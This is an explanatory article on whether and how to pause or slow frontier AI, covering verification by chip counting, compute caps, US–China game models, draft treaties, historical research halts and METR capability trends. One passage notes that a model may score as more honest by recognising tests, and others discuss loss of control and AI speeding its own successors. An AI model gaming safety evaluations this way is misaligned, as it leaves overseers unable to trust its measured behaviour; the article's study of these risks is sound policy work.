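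The leader has to discover the cheating and start training again before the follower catches up, so it has less and less time to respond. Gan works out when this would make the agreement not worth keeping. Each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, an unanswered breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries go back to racing. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance p of getting caught in time satisfies

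2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p),

which requires p to be at least 32%.

Monitoring costs more when inspectors have less time to reach that 32%. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 covers enough monitoring only if inspectors have at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

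Both governments could therefore review the agreement as late as month 18.9 and still find it worth continuing. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but after paying for them, each country would get only 0.7 from the agreement, compared with 1.0 from racing.

The date moves to month 25.5 if the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify it. Gan's simulation suggests this would cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third. That makes the agreement more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Inspectors can manage with 5.44 months.

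Other changes matter at least as much. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement remains worth keeping until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause is left for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. They also never agree if monitoring costs the original amount but the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement is worth keeping only until month 10.9.

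The exact dates aren't very reliable. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values assigned to survival and control, which determine the figures 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0. When he replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones from his simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even after catching a cheater, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Gan also models being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the main simulation a leader that resumes on schedule still reaches the most advanced AI first.

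The claim that catch-up time shrinks is more convincing, because it requires only that compute grows and that a rival can use it. By the same reasoning, a treaty that froze chip stocks as well as training would keep the catch-up time at 12 months, as long as methods didn't improve either. A five-year pause, like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed, probably needs such a freeze or much cheaper inspections.

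### Counting chips to verify a halt

Inspectors can detect a frontier training run more easily than they can monitor researchers' ideas, because the run needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a scheme based on this difference.

Inspectors would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence work, power consumption data and tips from whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory to prevent smuggling. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. There, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. They would need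 physical access until engineers had built tamper-resistant devices that could do the checking on the chips themselves.

The scheme would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit. Sixteen unmonitored H100 chips, each doing perhaps 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but about two weeks to reach 10²², so the rules for smaller runs would be much harder to enforce.

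Better training methods would also make the limit less effective over time. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years will achieve as much as one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is roughly twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research on algorithms too. Inspectors can't verify that ban by counting chips, so they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

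Without inspectors, outsiders can find big data centres much more easily than they can learn what is in them and who is using it. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's chips at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That range is too wide to reveal a secret project with 100,000 chips, which is enough to train a large model.

### Caps on compute for AI research

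Governments could also leave the chips running and limit what companies do with them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips and classify it by whether it helps make models more capable. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In a hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. A cap then cuts the capability share to 19%, and the company uses most of the freed chips to serve customers.

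Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (rapid recursive self-improvement) by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and would use it to set up something more durable.

Estimates of how much a cut in compute would slow AI progress vary. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* finds that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the most dangerous period of AI development last about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Gan's assumptions would imply a slowdown of only about 3.2 times at any given level of capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. That model assumes that software improvements alone cannot cause an explosion in AI progress, which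 is what many supporters of a compute cap worry about most.

A percentage cap also gets looser as companies buy chips. If a company cut capability research from 64% to 15% of its compute while its total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, it would be doing as much capability research as before in about a year and a half. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes avoiding this with a hard limit on total research compute, along with a progressive tax below that limit and a separate limit on each training run. Larsen and Dean's percentage would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

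Companies could try to cheat by running experiments on someone else's chips or by describing capability work as safety work. Larsen and Dean think additional auditing could keep the error at around 6% even if companies try hard to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid having to tell safety work from capability work. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, or give that 25% to outside safety organisations. A company could still use the published share for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and its rivals would get the results. But companies may keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety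 research less relevant to their best models. Requiring companies to use all their compute for customers would amount to a pause, although staff could still look for ways to run models more efficiently.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would need the same audits. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can break nearly any such rule on chips that auditors aren't monitoring. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favours combining a waiting period with a compute cap, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later. Under a proposal from the think tank IFP, companies would have to move resources away from automated AI research only once that research passed thresholds for severe risk.

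### How much compute safety researchers get

A pause would free a lot of chips, and its value depends partly on who gets them. Safety researchers need compute to train experimental models, test large ones and run the monitors that watch AI agents. In Gan's simulation of two countries, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety, the risk falls to 29%. If it gives all its compute to customers instead, the risk falls only to 71%.

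More chips alone don't speed up safety research very much, even in this model. Half of the progress needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. Increasing safety research's share of a company's compute 11-fold, from 5% to 55%, makes the research only about 2.2 times as fast.

The leading companies don't publish audited figures for how much compute their safety teams get. The 4% in Larsen and Dean's example is an illustration, and Gan's 5% is an assumption. If those figures are roughly right, the AI Futures Project's 25% would be at least five times the current share.

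In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using its 20%.

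Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the company's total over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 total is about 1.2% of the later one. A promise of a share of all future compute would have given the team far more.

Researchers outside the AI companies have much less computing power. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to the H100, shared by scientists in every field. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 320 Isambard-AIs. The British government's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, offers successful applicants up to £5 million of cloud computing, which is enough for many useful experiments but far too little to train a frontier model.

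Much safety research doesn't require training a strong AI system. Open-weight models let researchers outside AI companies examine and alter one without paying to train it. These researchers can also buy access to proprietary models, though they usually can't see inside them. They can't easily study how a problem changes during training at the largest scale, or test a method on a model that a company hasn't released. A pause with strict chip limits could also make their work harder, since a university laboratory with more than 16 H100 chips would have to move them into a monitored facility.

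### Whether the existing chips are already enough

All these plans assume that AGI will need a lot of compute. Byrnes, who expects it to come from a new algorithm, disagrees. In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* he writes that a "massive compute overhang" already exists and that current technology will be enough once somebody knows how to build AGI. If he is right, a halt on chip production comes too late, and the discovery could make even a small cluster that inspectors had not counted seriously dangerous.

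The past decade mostly suggests that AGI would take a lot of compute, since better models have generally come from using more of it, and Chinese companies with fewer chips have stayed slightly behind. But this evidence comes from large language models, and a different kind of AI might need far less. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently require a gigawatt.

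Byrnes uses this point to argue against hurrying towards AGI now so that less hardware is available when it arrives. If there is already more than enough hardware, hurrying doesn't help, because a few more years of chip production make little difference. That would weaken the overhang argument against a pause, but also the case for enforcing a pause by controlling access to chips. Governments would have to restrict research on algorithms instead, which is much harder to monitor.

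## Whether companies and governments could stop together

The main reply to people who think a pause is unlikely is that companies and countries could stop together. A company that pauses alone loses customers, and a country that pauses alone may lose its lead, but if they all stop at the same time, each keeps its position.

Companies would have trouble agreeing to pause on their own, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back better products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American and Chinese companies would therefore probably need help from their own governments to stop together. Critics usually say that neither government would help, because each country is better off racing no matter what the other does.

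### A game between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that answer with a model in which two states compete to develop superintelligence. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) One state, the front-runner, may be more capable than the other, the laggard. Each chooses once whether to race or pause. The winner's superintelligence is safe if it paused, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. Racing is faster, so it improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses.

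A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. W is the winner's advantage, so losing is worth nothing when W = 1 and as much as winning when W = 0. A catastrophe costs each state C. Let P be a state's chance of winning, s its own level of safety and s′ its rival's, where a pause counts as 1 and a race as 0.85. The state can then expect

P[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P)[s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

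P depends on the gap in capability, on who is racing, and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, being ahead or going faster raises P less. Suppose the two states are equally capable, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a state that races against a paused rival has an 82% chance. The table gives one state's expected payoff for three values of C.

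| What the state does | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and its rival pauses too | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races while its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pauses while its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races, and its rival races too | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a pause have in mind, and it holds until C reaches about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by copying its rival, so both will pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. Above about 8.9, pausing is better even against a rival that races, though only slightly when C is 10.

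A gap in capability makes the two states behave differently. If the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses even against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the front-runner stops and the laggard tries to overtake it, which is roughly what American opponents of a pause expect China to do. Above 3.6, both pause, and neither has to trust the other. Equally matched states do the same only once C reaches 8.9, so in this game a clear lead makes a moratorium easier if the catastrophe is bad enough.

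### The numbers people dispute

Nobody can measure C. If it stands for human extinction, it could easily be far above 10. But governments act on what they believe, so a president who thinks the danger is science fiction will act as if C were zero.

The 15% risk is also disputed. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. In their model, the same 15% also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so no government in it can believe that racing is both fast and nearly safe, as many real officials probably do. If a government thought racing brought the same speed with only a 1% risk, C would have to be about 38, not 1.6, before that government would match an equal rival's pause.

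Experts on war disagree about W, the winner's advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave that country without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would probably defeat such attempts. Other analysts expect spying to make any advantage short-lived. If losing were worth 30% as much as winning, the two thresholds for equal states would fall, one from 1.6 to 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to 5.9.

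The game's most important assumption about a pause, which gets less attention, is that a state that pauses never causes a catastrophe. This means a moratorium always lasts long enough for researchers to solve the safety problem. If the work needs decades and the moratorium lasts three years, pausing is worth less than its value in the table. The states also choose only once, so neither can cheat, get caught and face a response. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a game with many moves would be more realistic. They also point out that a state isn't a single player, since an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer a policy that helps it win.

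### Matching a rival's restraint

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if your rival does. If the rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if the risk is only 10% when both go slowly, rushing while the rival waits adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may be far more than winning is worth.

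Whether a government should match its rival's restraint depends on how bad it would be to lose. If it values a world it leads at 1, extinction at 0, and a world its rival leads at v, rushing alone gives it an expected value of 0.5. If both go slowly and the resulting world is halfway between one it leads and one its rival leads, it gets 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which exceeds 0.5 if v is above about 0.11. The government should therefore match its rival's restraint unless it thinks a world led by the rival would be worth less than a ninth of one it led itself. A government that considers Chinese or American dominance nearly as bad as extinction would keep racing.

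Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to go after hares alone. Carlsmith thinks the difference from a prisoner's dilemma matters because pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If each side announces that the other will obviously cheat, both will race, even though both would have kept an agreement. He also admits that real governments may be harder to deal with than the players in either game, because a leader who doesn't believe AI could escape control will rush regardless and won't want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

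When employees of the AI companies asked Washington in July to support an international effort to pace AI, some critics replied that the industry could simply stop by itself. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed that complaint along with naivety about China and regulatory capture, and found merit in all three. But if the companies are in a stag hunt, each would stop if the others did, so each has a good reason to ask for help in getting the others to stop. The complaint would be stronger if racing were each company's best choice whatever the others did, because the companies would then lose nothing by the request unless it succeeded.

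### Public support for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Of the Americans the institute polled, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

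Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but that poll dates from May 2023 and covered a different question, with 61% of respondents saying they thought AI threatened humanity's future. An AP-NORC survey from October 2026, reported in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), gives better support. In that survey, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities in every party chose "too fast".

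People can want slower AI because they worry about jobs, electricity or surveillance, and these results don't show what they would accept if China carried on. The *Statement* also doesn't mention AGI. A company could build AGI and use it to do most of the research towards superintelligence without breaking the proposed rule, as long as it stopped just short of that goal.

Governments did react to the first wave of warnings. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and the next month 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. National safety institutes followed. None of these measures stopped anyone from training a model, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues treat the measures as signs that leaders are taking loss of control more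 seriously, which may be true of some.

### What a treaty would have to do

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement to implement such a prohibition. It would ban large training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones and require inspections of all but the smallest groups of AI chips. It would also stop development earlier than the *Statement* would, before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. Once a system that dangerous exists, inspectors have to control everyone who might run it or train another.

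The United States and China would lead the coalition as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which could later admit others. Each could use its own intelligence services to verify the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but no other country had to, it might take a couple of years for others to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every state to join, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

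Countries that refused would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The paper compares this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. These means could include cyberattacks or bombing. Carlsmith warns that such attacks could start a war between great powers, which might itself endanger humanity's future.

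The halt would last as long as necessary, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problem after problem for years and experts agree that the methods work. They also want strong protection against misuse and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor.

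The draft has serious drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues list many of them. Everyone would miss out on some benefits of better AI, investors would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, because whoever controls the first superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, could end up with unrivalled power.

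They also allow existing data centres to keep running approved models, because closing them would be much less popular. This makes cheating easier, because a country that broke the agreement could start training quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if the coalition had dismantled the chips and factories.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress could make it inadequate. A year later, the same rules would be less effective because AI models do more of the research that produces their successors, and anyone can download an open-weight model that breaks into computer networks about as well as one Anthropic restricted in June. A treaty signed now would need to control how people use some existing models, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid because such control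 requires more invasive measures.

### Pausing before the talks

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for a treaty. The pause is meant to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and they offer the MIRI agreement as one of two models for the deal. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

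In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to stop as long as the other does, one side can make its promise believable by stopping first. But if the United States stopped first and the talks took long, it could lose its lead. The first Soviet–American negotiations on limiting nuclear weapons lasted two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972, and American AI companies are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. China could catch up during the talks, so it would have a reason to prolong them. To end the pause, the US government would have to decide that the talks had failed, probably while China was still promising progress.

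An American pause might also slow China, which would make the plan less risky, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, as the AI Futures Project points out. The group also suggests that domestic rules could come first and grow into an international deal, although in its own scenario, *AI 2040*, the deal comes first. Domestic rules could start with pacing, which would use up less of the American lead during negotiations than a full pause would.

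### How much time a lead can buy

In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, Amodei called the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows down "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to build a larger lead, then using part of that lead to work on safety. He suggested that with a two-year lead, American companies might spend six months making sure that what they build is safe. He said this was only a guess and might not work.

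On this view, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. Amodei now puts the lead over China at six to twelve months at most, and a quarter of that is six weeks to three months. The delays he has since supported are close to that range, and include six weeks for Anthropic's training run and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Lifland agrees that the lead is short, but he thinks that alignment needs many years and that only a deal with China can provide them.

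Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he expects great benefits from AI. However, the last step of his September plan involves coordinating with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but doubts the agreement could last. If the report is accurate, feasibility is a large part of his objection.

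Others object to giving up any of the lead. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". David Sacks has asked the companies to take responsibility for safety themselves instead of seeking rules for everyone. Trump has argued for racing with the line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

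In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military dominance over a country with more factories, engineers and energy. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those advantages irrelevant, it is harder to assume that the country that built it will stay in control of it. Bauschard adds that Amodei doesn't explain how China would react if the United States came close to the overwhelming advantage he wants.

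Rendall and colleagues think that when one state seems about to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals may attack while they still can, and that a crisis is more dangerous if neither side knows how strong the other's AI is. They argue that in a race, the United States might lose, end up at war, or win and then lose control of the AI it built.

### What China wants

Much of the argument depends on the intentions of China's government, which outsiders know little about. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Pethokoukis disagrees, citing Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's announcement of a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. But that is one company's plan, and OpenAI alone has committed a similar amount to compute for 2026.

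China has publicly supported international cooperation on AI but has not called for a halt. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, to help countries share the technology and agree on rules. The proposal could reflect an interest in safety, a desire for more influence over the rules, or both.

China has reasons both to accept and to reject a halt. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a halt would prevent it from using that advantage once AI does most of the research. But a halt that also froze the number of chips would leave China permanently behind, and Chinese leaders might suspect that this was its purpose. In the game that Roussel and colleagues describe, the player that is behind must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause. American negotiators might therefore have to offer China something besides safety,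 such as access to chips for uses that the agreement allows.

### When restraint backfires

Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks it can make things worse. His largest concern is that international restraint tends to concentrate power. A treaty that only bans training needs inspectors, but one that also lets safety research continue, and later approves more capable models, needs an institution that can judge the most advanced AI in the world. Such an institution would be hard to run without sharing algorithms among countries that don't trust each other, and whoever controlled it would be extremely powerful.

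Carlsmith also worries about unwisely giving ground to authoritarian states, and about clumsy rules that provoke a backlash without making anybody safer. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that countries could restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. Carlsmith likes that this wouldn't require a central authority, but considers it dangerously unstable, because it would break down once a country learned to defend its projects.

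Even so, Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might need it to survive but still refuse to prepare for it. He says that if restraint does prove necessary, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants governments to prepare now, so that they can stop development if the evidence gets worse.

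He is more hopeful about rules within one country than about treaties. Governments already make airlines and nuclear power stations show that they are safe, and he thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make at least as detailed a case to a neutral third party before proceeding. He also thinks people underestimate how fast politics can change once AI visibly transforms the world. In the Second World War the Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people and spent about six trillion in today's dollars. Governments can act on that scale when they are frightened, but the Allies feared an enemy that was already invading its neighbours.

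### What governments have agreed to

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the closest the American companies have come to a joint commitment. It is a one-page pact between the president and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

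Sacks treated the accord as a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text mentions possible future laws, so it doesn't rule out stricter rules. Less than two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and argued that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors would produce the worst outcomes. The accord doesn't change that race. Auditors may make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model, but the accord doesn't require any company to stop training new models.

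On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in official usage and asked Congress to write the term into law. If Congress does, anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence will need a different term, because "Super Intelligence" will legally mean AI in general.

The United States and China also took a small step together in September, during the Chinese leader's state visit to Washington. Amodei welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline wouldn't limit AI development, but it could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year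 before, and no AI incident has yet frightened the American and Chinese governments as much.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and make the most advanced AI illegal. Such a law would solve the problem between American companies, since none of them could gain by continuing while the others stopped. It would not bind China, so its effect would depend on whether China also held back or used the time to catch up. By Lifland's reasoning, the law could help start negotiations, while by Amodei's it would give up the whole American lead at once.

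### Earlier halts

Scientists have paused research together before. In July 1974, prominent American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, every scientist complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules under which most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

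The biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. They gave up a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and hardly any business depended on the results. Public agencies paid for much of the research and could refuse to fund anyone who ignored the rules. The biologists also had a good idea of what would make the work safer, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, while AI researchers would have to stop without knowing what would allow them to start again.

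The history of biological weapons is closer to Lifland's plan, and less encouraging. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory. A large data centre is easier to find than a weapons laboratory, but a small team improving algorithms may be even harder to find.

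Dozens of states have given up nuclear weapons programmes, but the strongest powers kept theirs, and an AI treaty would have to restrain the strongest powers. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. One reason, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. The nuclear treaties could also survive a little cheating, because a few hidden missiles mattered little between countries that had thousands, whereas a single hidden AI training run could matter a great deal if it produced the first superintelligence.

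## Whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities

An agreement to stop would be most valuable if safety research were well behind capabilities and could use the time to catch up. Safety research keeps pace if the developers of each new model already have the methods to make it safe. The field could double its output every year and still fall further behind if each year's models needed three times as much work as the previous year's.

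Neither capability nor safety has an agreed measure. Tests can rank models by capability, but a model that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40. Safety is even harder to measure. Researchers can count how often a model lies in a test, but if the count falls, the model may have become more honest or just better at recognising tests. Scores also don't cover failures that nobody has found yet, including some of the most worrying ones.

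### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

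Suppose a safety project needs 24 months of serial work, which hiring more people wouldn't shorten. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(24/3.6), or about 102, by the time it finishes. If developers stop all capability research for six of those months, horizons grow for only 18 months, by a factor of 32. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours.

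| What developers do during the 24 months | Growth in time horizon | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 102× | 2,740 hours |
| Stop completely for 6 months | 32× | 860 hours |
| Stop completely for 12 months | 10× | 270 hours |
| Work at half speed throughout | 10× | 270 hours |
| Stop completely for 18 months | 3.2× | 86 hours |

Without a slowdown, models would be able to do jobs that take a person well over a working year by the time the results arrived. With a six-month pause, they would be able to do jobs that take about five months, which is still far beyond what the researchers' models could do when they started.

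The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% change either way would put growth over the 24 months between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

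Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't apply to the more recent gains.

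A more serious objection is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 33-fold in only about 18 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that the table overstates both the starting point and the growth rate.

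Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests a reason safety research might lag behind capabilities. It found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

A model's time horizon doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A model that can do a year's bookkeeping may be harmless, while one with a short horizon might be able to explain how to make a virus more deadly. The danger also depends on what a model tries to do and what its users let it control, so a hundredfold longer horizon doesn't mean a hundred times the risk. But longer horizons do make safety work harder, because an agent that works alone for months takes far more actions that somebody has to check.

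Measuring capabilities will also become more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If each task took 2,700 hours, the total would be 270,000 hours, or about 135 working years. Evaluators would need another way to measure capabilities well before tasks became that long.

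### AI that speeds up AI research

Part of the growth now comes from AI models working on their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it.

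Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave governments and the public to debate a slowdown with much weaker evidence than the companies have.

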